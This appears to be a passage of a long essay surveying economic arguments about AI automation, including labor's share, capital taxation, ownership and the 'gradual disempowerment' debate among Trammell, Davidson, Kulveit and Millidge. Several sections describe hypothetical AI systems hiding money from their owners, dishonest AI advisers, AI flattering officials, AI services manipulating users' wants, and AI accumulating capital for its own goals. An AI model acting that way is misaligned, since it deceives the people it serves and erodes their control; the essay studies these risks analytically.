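u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

L is now the fraction of people's time that they spend on human-intrinsic goods, and N is the quality of what machines offer. If N(1 − e^−K) is greater than 1, people don't want human-intrinsic goods even when they are free. Trammell compares this to a rich passenger who prefers a driverless Waymo and would not take an Uber with a human driver even if the ride were free.

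The formula gives an all-or-nothing result because, under its assumptions, the tenth hour of machine entertainment is as enjoyable as the first. If people get tired of machine entertainment, they will want some human entertainment too. A taxi ride is also a poor example of a human-intrinsic good, since few passengers care who drives. One reader of the essay objects that a tantra workshop led by a robot is "not a tantra workshop at all", rather than a worse one.

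Other human-made goods hardly compete for people's time. A hand-stitched suit takes no longer to wear than a factory-made one, though Trammell replies that wearing it means not wearing a more comfortable and better-looking suit. The argument about time is most persuasive for entertainment, where human performers and machines compete for the audience's time.

### New goods

Trammell expects the labor share to fall mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, where people produce horses, cheese, yurts and songs. The economists might predict that people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and will spend nearly all their income on singers. A thousand years later, singers' share of spending is still close to zero, largely because people now buy goods like cars and smartphones that no number of horses could replace.

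He makes the same point about Coca-Cola. If the only other soft drink were 7Up, and its supply grew without limit while the supply of Coke stayed fixed, Coke's share of soda spending would eventually rise. But other companies introduced new drinks, and the original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today.

Another version of his formula measures the effect of new goods:

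u = N(1 − e^−K/N) + (1 − e^−L)

N now represents the range of machine-made goods that people know how to produce. Start with K and N both equal to 10 and human work fixed at 1, so that labor's share is 9 percent. If K rises tenfold to 100, the result depends on how fast the range of goods grows:

| Range of goods, N | Labor's share of spending |
|---|---|
| 10 (no new goods) | 99% |
| 30 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

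The labor share thus depends on whether invention keeps up with production, and Trammell expects AI to help it do so. But he acknowledges that capital's share can fall even when inventions raise utility without limit, if each doubling of capital adds less utility than the one before.

The two historical examples don't by themselves imply that the labor share will fall. Mongolia shows that songs need not come to dominate the economy, but people have helped make almost every new good since then, including Coca-Cola's rivals, so labor could have kept a high share throughout. To predict a falling labor share, Trammell also has to assume that machines will invent and make the new goods without people.

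People's preference for human performers may also be stronger than their loyalty to a drink. Trammell accepts that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch bots, and that they may always prefer football played by humans.

Imas argues instead that craftsmen lost ground to factories because most customers were too poor to pay extra for handmade goods, and that this will change as incomes rise. He points to today's billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and art. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell replies that people are already hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers. He adds that nobody could have predicted the budget of an American earning $40,000 by studying a rich person in medieval England.

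The two economists disagree less than they appear to in this exchange, because Imas accepts that labor's share may fall and claims only that it will not fall to zero.

### The knife-edge objection

Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that a labor share of zero is a "knife-edge" case, one that requires extreme assumptions. He was replying to an earlier essay in which Trammell and Patel argue that AI will drive labor's share to zero, and that little short of a global progressive tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht says that Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, reached much the same conclusion as he did. According to Albrecht, the labor share reaches zero only if one of two conditions holds:

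- Capital and labor are perfect substitutes, with an infinite elasticity of substitution, so there is no task in which people have a comparative advantage.
- The elasticity is finite but above one, and capital grows without bound. For this, the return on one more unit of capital must exceed depreciation plus the return that savers require for waiting, at every level of capital, forever.

Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because machines become obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers require a 3 percent return, capital must always earn more than 33 percent a year before depreciation.

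In the CES production function, if the elasticity is two and technology stays constant, capital stops accumulating when its share of income reaches

A/(depreciation + required return)

where A is what a unit of capital can produce without labor. If A is 0.25, labor's share settles at about 24 percent. If A is more than 0.33, capital never stops growing and labor's share goes to zero.

The second condition holds for every value of A above 0.33, not just at a single point, so "knife-edge" is too strong a term for it. In the earlier growth example, where A was 0.5 and depreciation was 5 percent, capital would easily meet it. But Albrecht is right that the condition is hard to meet when machines become obsolete quickly.

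The two conditions are also incomplete. Perfect substitution takes labor's share to zero only if capital also keeps growing. And in Korinek and Suh's model, when machines take over 12 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the labor share vanishes even though the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.5, because automation keeps changing how firms produce. More usefully, Albrecht points out that the labor share could fall a long way and then settle at a level where workers still matter. Trammell thinks a share below 5 percent would have much the same implications as zero, but a share of 24 percent would not.

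### A labor share earned by a few

Trammell points out that the earnings of a few top entertainers alone could keep the labor share high. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of national income, but these entertainers earn 90 percent of that. Everyone else's wages then add up to 6 percent of national income, though the labor share looks normal.

How widely demand for human-intrinsic goods spreads income depends largely on which of these goods people want. If everyone spends two hours a day with a personal teacher or carer who works six hours, the economy needs one worker for every three people. If everyone spends those two hours watching performers with audiences of 10,000, one performer working six hours is enough for 30,000 people. Imas's broad relational sector would therefore spread income much more widely than Trammell's concerts.

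Widely shared wages would also keep people from depending on the state. In the conversation with Patel, Imas worried about a future in which people can no longer earn a living by working and rely on government checks for their basic needs. Whoever is in power could stop the payments. Drago and Laine fear that governments will lose their financial reason to look after citizens. A government that taxed the wages of many teachers and carers would keep that reason, but if a few stars earned most of those wages, it would have a financial reason to look after only the stars.

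Even widely shared wages would not give workers the power they have at a bottleneck. In Trammell's first example, labor receives 99 percent of spending when there are 10 units of machine-made goods per person. If everyone stopped working, utility would fall by 6 percent, from 10.63 to 10. Consumers would give up almost three-quarters of their machine-made goods to avoid this, because the last of those goods are worth so little to them, so the strikers could win a lot of wealth. But factories, power stations and automated police would keep running. In the two-task bottleneck economy, where labor also received 99 percent of income, a strike would have stopped all production.

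## Who would own the output and whether owners would control it

If labor's share of income fell to 5 percent, the other 95 percent would go to the owners of capital. Those owners could all be people, since AI systems own nothing today. But one party can own capital while another receives its income and a third decides how to use it. When a worker saves through a pension fund, the fund holds the shares, the worker eventually receives the income, and company managers decide which factories to build. So even if people still owned all the capital, most of them might receive little of the income, and the owners might make few of the decisions.

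### Ownership after full automation

In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts this. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that he was wrong about the past but probably right about the future. As long as machines needed workers, accumulating capital raised wages and lowered the return on capital, which limited inequality. Full automation would remove that limit. The paper defines full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can make every product or a close substitute. People might still work, even for high wages, but production would not depend on them.

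Who gains from automation depends first on who owns capital at the start. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Stocks are more concentrated than other wealth. The richest 1 percent of US households own 54 percent of the public stock that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 percent.

Suppose output per person rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, capital receives 95 percent of it, and people own all capital in the same proportions as US households own stocks. The last column of the table shows what happens if the government taxes capital income at 10 percent and pays the money out equally.

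| Group | Share of stocks | Capital income per person | Capital income plus payment, after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 51,300 | 46,265 |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4,117 | 3,800 |
| Next 40% | 6% | 143 | 223 |
| Poorer half | 1% | 19 | 112 |

Without the tax, someone in the poorer half receives 19 from capital, less than a fifth of today's average income. The tax funds a payment of 95 to each person, nearly today's average income, on top of any wages. But the richest tenth still receive about 85 percent of capital income, so they decide how to spend or invest most of the economy's output. For everyone else to receive half of capital income, the tax would have to be about 52 percent.

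The table exaggerates inequality by treating all capital like stocks. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and Trammell and Patel expect automation to add little to the value of an ordinary house. The median US house costs as much as 400 acres of Montana pasture, so most of its value comes from the building and the neighborhood rather than from land that a robot factory might need.

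They also expect the gap to widen. The rich already save more, and they can invest in young private companies that most people cannot. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Today, new founders regularly become richer than people with old fortunes. If AI systems start the companies instead, someone will own each of those systems, and this source of turnover will disappear.

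Inheritance would then matter much more. Today, young people save out of their wages, and the capital they build up raises the wages of the next generation. Without that cycle, children would start with only what their parents passed on, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich families to put more of their money into trusts that heirs cannot spend quickly. US law generally requires charitable foundations to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, but this would hardly slow their growth if capital earned many times that. In the long run, nearly everything would belong to those who started out rich, saved the most and weighed higher returns against the risk of losing everything.

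Poor countries would face the same problem. They have grown quickly by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, but this strategy would fail once equipment no longer needed workers.

These economic claims follow fairly directly from the premises. They also depend on property staying secure, so the result is extreme inequality among people, some of whom still own everything.

### Taxing capital

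Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, preferably a global one. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidize small ones. People would have spent about half of the money they leave behind if they had lived longer, so taxing inheritances discourages saving less than other taxes on capital do. A tax on land and minerals would not discourage saving or drive investment abroad, but it cannot raise more than natural resources earn, about 5 percent of income.

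A tax on capital slows growth when capital drives it. In the earlier example where capital earned 45 percent a year and investors chose growth of 10 percent, a 10 percent tax on returns would cut growth to about 8.9 percent. After 30 years, output would be 27 percent lower than without the tax, though still nearly 13 times its starting level.

One reply, which Trammell and Patel credit to the economist Tom Holden, is that governments could tax consumption instead. They accept that this could make after-tax incomes more equal. A flat consumption tax would not discourage saving, because it would take the same fraction whether people spent their money now or later. But ownership could still become concentrated. If equal incomes were the only goal, they write, the state might as well own all capital and share out what it produces. Their reason for redistributing capital itself is to keep power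 widely distributed too.

Albrecht objects that a capital tax would hurt workers for as long as production still needs them. Consider a 20 percent tax on returns after depreciation in the economy used earlier to examine his knife-edge argument, where labor's share settles at 24 percent. Savers who require 3 percent after tax now need 3.75 percent before it, so they accumulate less capital. In the long run, total wages fall by 6.5 percent, while the tax raises only 5.9 percent of the original wage bill, so workers would be slightly worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue. The objection no longer applies once machines can do every task, because wages then don't depend on how much capital there is. A capital tax could therefore be a mistake early in the transition but become the main protection against poverty later.

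Owners can also move their capital abroad in response to a tax. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax on capital. If capital earns 5 percent a year and the investor sends all new investment to the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in about a decade. If capital earns 100 percent a year, this takes less than a year. Robot factories would also no longer have to stay near skilled workers.

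Countries can sometimes force tax havens to cooperate. In 2010, the United States got Switzerland to give up bank secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to banks that did not report their American customers. But under full automation, a tax haven could attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it. Whether governments could tax capital therefore depends mainly on their power and willingness to cooperate, since the output to pay for redistribution would certainly exist.

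### The case that ownership and taxes are enough

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough, Tom Davidson argues against the economic part of the disempowerment argument. He accepts that people will stop earning wages but questions whether their share of income would fall. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition among copies would keep those wages close to the cost of running the systems. If AI wages stay high anyway, governments can tax them at more than 50 percent.

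Davidson also doesn't see why competition would favor AI systems that own capital. A person who wants to compete can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, leave it unsupervised, and still own the proceeds. People who know nothing about investing can let an AI invest for them, as they might use a venture capital fund today.

To spread ownership more widely, he suggests that the state tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the interest. Their income would not depend on a new government decision every year. Trammell and Patel mention a similar limit on spending that would stop poorer people from using up the assets they and their heirs will have to live on.

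Davidson's rule would protect people's income better than their influence. Suppose the public receives a tenth of all capital, which earns 45 percent a year, while the total stock of capital grows by 10 percent. If people spend all their interest, their income stays the same, but after 30 years they own only 0.6 percent of the total. A slightly stricter rule, requiring them to reinvest 22 percent of the interest, would preserve their tenth.

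Davidson's argument relies on economics until the AI starts investing. From then on, it also depends on alignment, meaning that an AI system does what the people it works for want. He acknowledges this condition when he says the AI can look after people's money "absent sabotage from misaligned AI".

### Property rights without workers

Kulveit's reply to Davidson begins by arguing that property rights exist only because the state enforces them, though people in the United States and Britain tend to think of these rights as very stable. If people live on dividends or tax-funded payments instead of wages, much more depends on the state continuing to enforce them.

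Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that wages limit the damage when property rights fail. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This is a good answer, because under full automation everyone is in the pensioner's position and a single confiscation could be permanent.

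The likelihood of confiscation depends on why states respect the public's property. Some economists argue that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers, who could easily organize. If so, democracy might not survive the loss of that power. Trammell and Patel reply that people can have "real power" by being able to destroy things as well as by being needed to produce them. AI may put destructive power within more people's reach, they argue, for example by making it easier to engineer viruses. They hope that societies could deliberately preserve enough of this power to give everyone a say, much as people now go to the gym because work no longer keeps them fit.

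This is the weakest part of their essay. A government that could protect itself with robots would have strong reason to take dangerous weapons away from the public, and most of the public would want it to. Votes, courts and constitutions are more likely to keep property secure. But these institutions would have to work without the support they now get from the state's need for workers and soldiers, and growth models can't show whether they could.

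### Whether AI systems could accumulate capital

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that people would lose their share of the economy even if they started out owning all of it and nobody broke the law. His main evidence is the decline of Europe's landowning aristocrats. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they controlled politics and held most of the capital, which industry needed in huge amounts. Within 100 to 200 years, they had become minor or irrelevant.

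Landowners fell behind partly because the new wealth came from factories, railways and mines instead of farmland, and much of it went to newcomers who started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Landowners could have kept up by buying a share of everything, but Millidge doubts that this is possible when growth comes from companies that are new or closed to outsiders, and even now nobody can buy a fund that holds every start-up.

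Investors also cannot tell exactly how much a new project is worth. Suppose an AI agent needs $100 million to build a factory. It correctly predicts that the factory will return $200 million, but investors expect only $120 million. If it offers them $130 million, they accept and the agent keeps $70 million. Millidge calls this value leakage and argues that even a leak of 1 percent would eventually dilute the original owners' share to almost nothing.

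The share of capital that people keep depends heavily on how much of their returns leaks to AI systems. Suppose all capital earns 25 percent a year and everyone reinvests their returns. If 1 percent of the returns on human-owned capital leaks to AI systems each year, people still own 94 percent of capital after 30 years. If half of the returns leak, people own about 4 percent. Their capital would still have grown 34-fold, so they would be very wealthy but disempowered relative to AI systems. Millidge thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of the value from new growth, so the second case is the relevant one if AI systems take the place of today's newcomers.

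But the industrialists who overtook the aristocracy were people who could own factories. If the law lets only people own things, the $70 million belongs to whoever owns the agent, so wealth moves between people but stays in human ownership. It would leave human ownership only if the law let AI systems hold property, or if misaligned systems hid the money from their owners. Millidge concedes that companies have little direct reason to build AI agents that work for their own benefit. He expects such agents to appear through mistakes, hostile people, or companies gradually giving their systems more autonomy.

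The aristocrats may also be a poor model for humanity as a whole. A reader commenting on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* notes that the aristocrats were never a single class with a common interest in stopping industry. The reader's other disagreement is about values rather than ownership. They think a peaceful handover to AI systems that deserve moral concern might be no worse than leaving the future to our children.

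### Companies run by AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose the "A-corp", a company that identifiable people would own and AI systems would run. It is meant to help courts establish which AI caused a harm, which is difficult when systems can copy, merge and delete themselves. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, but it could act only through a digital certificate that its owner gave to an AI manager. Delaware's company law, by contrast, requires directors to be human.

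An owner would have strong control over an A-corp, because she could take all its assets as dividends and close it. But Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to generally match those of its senior AI managers, because badly run A-corps would go bankrupt and the survivors would be those whose managers firmly controlled resources. They add that an owner might let successful managers use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. If an A-corp earned 20 percent a year and the owner's other investments earned 15 percent, she could give up as much as 4 percentage points to keep the managers working and still earn more than she would elsewhere. An obedient AI would not need to be paid, so owners would make this bargain only if alignment were imperfect.

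Arbel and colleagues respond to the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by arguing that someone will receive the income from automation, and without A-corps it may well be a few AI companies. They add that governments could tax and regulate A-corps, and that people would still have the vote. They also suggest that taxes might discourage AI systems less than people, since an AI may have no use for leisure. A public register of A-corps, each with a known human owner, would make AI income easier to tax, but it would do less to help owners understand or direct what their companies do.

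That problem exists even without A-corps, since shareholders already leave most decisions to managers. Millidge adds that managers know far more about the business and care more about it than someone with small stakes in hundreds of companies. AI managers would think faster and could coordinate better with one another. A shareholder could still vote to replace them, but she would probably rely on another AI to advise her on whether to do so and to suggest a replacement. An honest and capable adviser would make her vote more effective than it is today, but with a dishonest or incapable one, she would receive income from her shares only for as long as the managers chose to pay it. Both outcomes are possible with the same shareholders, profits and laws, so the economics of ownership cannot settle which would happen.

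### A few people or nobody

Losing control to a small elite is different from everyone losing control. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses the first possibility, in which a few immortal trillionaires own most of what humanity could ever have. Trammell and Patel's argument also leads to this outcome, as does the intelligence curse.

Davidson believes that most of the convincing routes to gradual disempowerment lead either to extreme concentration of power or to AI systems whose goals are not aligned with anyone's. He doesn't see how competition alone would disempower the dozens of people who run the leading states and AI companies, because they could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen and are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that a future in which AI is aligned and everyone loses power anyway is about a tenth as likely as extreme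 concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Limits on investing also favor a human elite. The person replying for Kulveit noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, even with an AI adviser. Another reader answered that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. If so, the rules mainly shift wealth toward people allowed to invest.

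Kulveit rejects the idea that dozens of people control large states and companies. He thinks the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the institution. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the government, with officials approving whatever the systems recommend. Systems that instead obeyed one person, such as a president, would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asks why officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals.

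One of the disempowerment paper's authors answered in the same discussion that a leader might accept a bargain in which he stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI then takes over. Once some leaders had accepted, the others might have to follow or lose to them. Davidson, in his own attempt to defend the argument, similarly imagines hundreds of powerful people who distrust one another, use AI systems that flatter them, and come to believe that handing over control is harmless. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely.

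Kulveit's historical example is HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. It descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the 13th century, when the king had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money. It still works in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in what it does, which shows that an owner can keep formal ownership after losing control. But the king lost his power to Parliament, partly through a civil war and a revolution, and the aristocrats lost theirs to industrialists and voters. Power passed to other people each time because institutions needed people to run them. History therefore offers plenty of evidence that owners can lose control, but no evidence that everyone can lose it, which could happen only once institutions could run without people.

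## Consumer welfare and human influence as measures of disempowerment

Institutions that could run without people might still look after them well. An economist who judges an economy by how well it satisfies consumers would then see little wrong. Kulveit and colleagues would call this situation relative disempowerment, and they consider it an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls, because people could no longer direct resources toward goals they had chosen.

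"Gradual Disempowerment" uses both consumer welfare and human influence as standards. It defines an aligned economy as one that gives humans what they want, and disempowerment as the inability to command resources or influence outcomes. Under these definitions, if an economy gave people everything they wanted but would never respond to a change in their wishes, it would be aligned but its people would still be disempowered.

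### The two claims of consumer sovereignty

Consumer sovereignty is the principle that consumers' choices decide what the economy produces and are the standard for judging the result. Rothenberg's encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* separates the descriptive claim, that production serves the wants of final consumers and markets respond to those wants, from the normative claim, that any economy, with or without markets, should be judged by how well it fulfills those wants.

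The economist William Harold Hutt popularized the term "consumer sovereignty" in a 1936 book. He called consumers sovereign when, as citizens, they had not handed over to political institutions the power they have through buying or refusing to buy. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, shows that Hutt defended the principle mainly because he valued liberty. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, likewise finds that Hutt was concerned with who holds power in a free society and only briefly considered consumers' welfare. Consumer sovereignty was therefore originally closer to a measure of influence than of welfare.

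Abba Lerner, a socialist who admired markets, put more weight on what people receive. His basic idea was to let everybody have what they prefer whenever this requires no sacrifice from anyone else. In a review of Lerner's 1944 book *The Economics of Control*, James Meade describes Lerner's ideal as a controlled economy in which prices follow consumers' free choices.

Rothenberg points out that an economy can satisfy people's wants without giving them free choice, and the reverse. A planner could use questionnaires to find out what people want and produce exactly that. Another could produce whatever it liked and let people choose freely among the goods, at prices set so that everything sold. An AI system with complete information about everyone's tastes could make the questionnaires unnecessary, so people could be satisfied without choosing anything.

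### How economists measure welfare

Economists often express a gain in welfare as an amount of money. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), a calculator for policies that affect growth, values a policy at the cash payment today that would make people equally well off without it. Other measures combine several aspects of life. Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being* describes one that covers consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality. In 2007, consumption per person in France was 60 percent of the US level, but France did better on other indicators, so consumption alone understated French welfare.

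GDP is a poor proxy for welfare partly because having more of the same goods eventually makes people little better off. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836, when there were no antibiotics for him to buy.

GDP can even be higher in a world where people are worse off. Suppose productivity grows by 5 percent a year in producing food and 1 percent a year in performing string quartets. If food is the only good, GDP grows by 5 percent a year forever. If somebody invents the string quartet, people are better off, but Baumol's cost disease shifts their spending toward music and pulls GDP growth down toward 1 percent. GDP is eventually far higher in the world without music.

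Trammell and Jones propose to measure welfare through the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in 10,000, the VSL is $10 million. Since someone who dies loses the rest of her life,

VSL = remaining lifetime utility / utility of one more dollar

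The VSL can therefore rise because life has improved or because an extra dollar has become less useful. Saving behavior helps to separate the two. If savings earn 5 percent a year and a person discounts the future by 1 percent, she will save more until she expects a dollar to be worth about 4 percent less to her each year. This gives

growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + discount rate − interest rate

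In one of Trammell and Jones's two baseline estimates for the United States, the value of a statistical life (VSL) grew by 6.0 percent a year between 1940 and 2024, the discount rate was 1 percent and the interest rate averaged 4.7 percent. These figures imply that lifetime utility grew by 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold in total, whereas a conventional calculation based on consumption gives only a doubling.

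The estimate is sensitive to the period and interest rate chosen. The same data imply that lifetime utility fell by about a fifth between 1980 and 2024. The baseline interest rate is one percentage point above the Treasury bill rate. If the right rate is four points above it, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

Full automation would make the method harder to use. In the earlier example where capital earned 45 percent a year and investors discounted the future by 5 percent, the VSL would have to grow by 40 percent a year just to keep lifetime utility constant. Economists now estimate the VSL largely from the extra pay for dangerous jobs. If few people still had jobs, economists would have to rely on other choices, such as what people pay for safer cars.

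In principle, the VSL reflects all the things that make life worth living, among which Trammell and Jones include freedom. If people valued their influence and knew they were losing it, the measure might register the loss, but it would miss a loss they didn't notice.

### Well-being and agency

In lectures published in 1985, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished well-being from agency. A person's well-being is how well her own life goes, and her agency is her ability to pursue whatever goals she values. For example, a nurse who leaves a comfortable job to work in a war zone may give up some well-being to do what matters most to her.

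Sen also distinguished control, which means making a choice oneself, from effective power, which means getting the outcome one would have chosen, whoever makes the choice. Rothenberg's example of a doctor fits this distinction. A patient who lets a doctor decide her treatment gives up control but keeps effective power if the doctor does what she would want.

Suppose an automated economy sends every family goods worth $1 million a year without asking what they want, and the families love what they get. Their welfare is high, but they have no control. Whether they have effective power depends on what would happen if they changed their minds. A family that tired of its house would have power over its own consumption if it soon received a different one, but not if the same goods kept arriving, in which case it was only lucky that the goods had suited it.

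Even families with power over their own consumption might have none over anything else. They might care whether forests survive, whether their country goes to war, or how much of the countryside becomes data centers. A larger allowance would raise their welfare without giving them a say in any of this.

A defender of the welfare standard could reply that a single shopper or voter already has almost no effect on a large economy, yet most people do not feel disempowered. But large numbers of people can still change what the economy does when things go badly. This matters even to someone who cares only about welfare. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that the goods would stop coming, and people could do nothing to restore them, there would be about a 40 percent chance of losing them within 50 years, and this year's welfare figures would not show that risk.

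### Wants that the economy shapes

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that production creates many of the wants it satisfies, through advertising and people's desire to keep up with their neighbors. He called this the dependence effect. If people want a product only because companies persuaded them to, satisfying that want is weak evidence that the product makes them better off.

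Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that, beyond the most basic wants, people learn nearly all their wants from others. Nobody is born wanting to read a particular novel, but literature is still valuable. Hayek accepted that producers influence tastes, but argued that no single producer can determine them, because each competes with many others.

Both have a point, and standard welfare measures are not enough to choose between them. Suppose a woman values an hour of gardening at $10 and an hour of video at $6. A video service gradually changes her tastes until she values gardening at $4 and video at $12, so she switches to video. She gains $8 an hour if the switch is judged by her new tastes, but loses $4 an hour if it is judged by her old ones. Consumer sovereignty is the principle that her wants should be satisfied, but it doesn't specify whether to use her old tastes or her new ones.

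The VSL has the same problem. Pethokoukis's *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes Trammell and Jones's caveat that the VSL may have risen partly because people have become more averse to death for other reasons, such as losing their belief in heaven. An AI companion that made its users more afraid of dying could therefore raise their measured welfare without improving their lives.

A measure of influence can also mislead when something has shaped people's wants. If the woman went back to gardening, shops would sell her a spade, so the economy still responds to what she wants. But the video service has a large influence over those wants. Frederic Benham, an economist who shared many of Hutt's views, was not troubled by advertising. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, Benham wrote that a monarch whose slaves advise and cajole him is still a monarch. But a monarch can keep the title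 after losing power, as in Britain, where the crown long ago lost control of its own tax authority.

In 2026, Kulveit compared people living among far more capable AI systems with a five-year-old living with her parents. Her parents can change what she wants, sometimes by manipulating her but often just by explaining consequences or showing her something new. She will probably also pick up their religion. The law protects children from some kinds of influence because they know little and are easy to sway, and Kulveit suggests that adults may need similar protection from AI.

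The comparison shows how someone can lose influence without anyone lying to her or forcing her to do anything. But a child usually has one set of parents, whereas an adult could consult several competing AI systems. Hayek's reply would still be persuasive if those systems gave her different advice and she could tell which had served her well. It would be much less persuasive if a single assistant chose her news, entertainment and purchases, or if every rival earned money by holding her attention, as in the clickbait example, where competition made the problem worse.

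A law meant to protect people's influence could take it away if it let officials decide which wants were genuine. In a 1972 passage that Econlib (2019) quotes, Lerner recalled a teacher who answered his request with "You do not want that." He still got angry when people dismissed others' preferences as not genuine because advertising had influenced them. A more modest test is whether people approve of the change in their tastes once they understand how it happened. A taste for clickbait fails this test when viewers regret the time they spent on it, while a learned love of opera probably passes.

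### A few human owners

Humanity as a whole can keep all its influence while most people have almost none. Suppose that out of every 100 people, one receives $901,000 a year and the other 99 receive $1,000 each. The economist Ludwig von Mises described capitalism as a democracy in which every penny is a ballot paper, and by that count the richest 1 percent would cast about 90 percent of the votes.

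Hutt thought each person's preferences ought to have equal influence. He hoped mass production would help, because goods for the poor often become cheaper to make in large numbers, so markets might serve poor people's tastes well despite their small budgets. This is plausible for goods such as bread and shoes, but mass production gives the poor no influence over what rich people do with the land, factories and laboratories they own.

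*The Concept of Consumers' Sovereignty*, from the libertarian Mises Institute, rejects Hutt's idea that consumers rule over producers, because a producer can pursue his own goals if he accepts a lower income. Most businesses can do this only to a limited extent, since they would go bankrupt if they ignored their customers for long, but an owner who already had 90 percent of all income could ignore them indefinitely.

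Welfare measures that account for inequality would show a serious problem here. Under the logarithmic utility function that economists often use, this economy is only as good as one in which everyone receives $1,070, although average income is $10,000. But if the rich person gave away enough to bring everyone to $10,000, measured welfare would be as high as if everyone had owned equal shares all along, even though the other 99 would be comfortable only as long as she chose to keep giving.

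### AI systems as consumers

Welfare economics has no settled way to judge whether anyone would benefit if AI systems spent most of the economy's output on their own goals. Consumer sovereignty is the principle that an economy should satisfy consumers, but it doesn't define who counts as a consumer. Economists have rarely needed a definition until now, because companies ultimately produced for human households. An AI system that spent money on its own goals would be neither a household nor a company acting for its owners.

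Economists usually treat welfare as getting what one wants. By that standard, an AI system that achieved its goals would be doing well. If welfare instead requires feelings, the system could do well only if it has them, and nobody knows how to establish whether it does. In Sen's terms, an AI system might have agency without well-being.

Economists measuring welfare would also have to decide how many AI consumers there were. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2024) estimates that consumption per person has grown by about 2 percent a year worldwide since 1960, but that welfare has grown by more than 6 percent a year if economists add up everyone's welfare instead of averaging it. In its calculation, 1 percent more people is worth nearly as much as a 3 percent rise in consumption per person. If every copy of an AI system counted as a person, a company could raise total welfare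 enormously by running more copies, without improving any human life. Averaging would avoid this, but economists would still have to decide whether to count a thousand identical copies as one consumer or a thousand.

Companies can also choose what their AI systems want. Rothenberg worries that if advertisers can easily manipulate people's wants, it may be more efficient to produce whatever is cheap and persuade people to want it. A company that built its own AI consumers could design them to want those cheap products from the start.

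Measuring human influence avoids these problems, because spending that people cannot redirect or stop is outside their influence, whether or not it benefits the AI systems. The measure doesn't settle whether losing that influence would be bad, and someone who believed that AI systems had lives worth living might accept the loss.

### Indicators of influence

The labor share is the easiest indicator to obtain, and some economists use something close to it as a measure of power. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, defines human economic power as

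human wages / (human wages + AI wages)

where each term is the total earned by that kind of worker. This leaves out capital income and spending. If every household owned an equal part of all AI systems and nobody worked, people could own and buy everything, yet their economic power would be zero.

The index also depends on what AI earns. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work and the human wage has fallen to about 1 percent of its old level. If AI labor earns nearly as much as people used to, human power is 0.1 percent under Stiefenhofer's formula. But he expects the AI wage to approach zero. If it falls to a ten-thousandth of the old human wage, human power rises to 93 percent, even though people earn and decide no more than they did when the AI wage was high.

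Other indicators measure spending and decisions. The table applies three of them to the four cases. It assumes that machines do all the work, so the labor share is zero in every row.

| Case | Human consumption as a share of output | Share of purchases that people decide | Whether output would change if people wanted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system sends people goods they like, without asking | 80% | None | No |
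| People choose freely, but AI services shape their wants | 80% | Most | Yes, but the services influence what people want |
| A few owners direct everything and support everyone else | 80% | All, but only a few people decide | Only if the owners wanted otherwise |
| AI systems spend 90% of output on their own goals | 10% | 10% | Only the part that people buy |

Human consumption as a share of output identifies only the last case, and it can't distinguish that case from owners saving for later.

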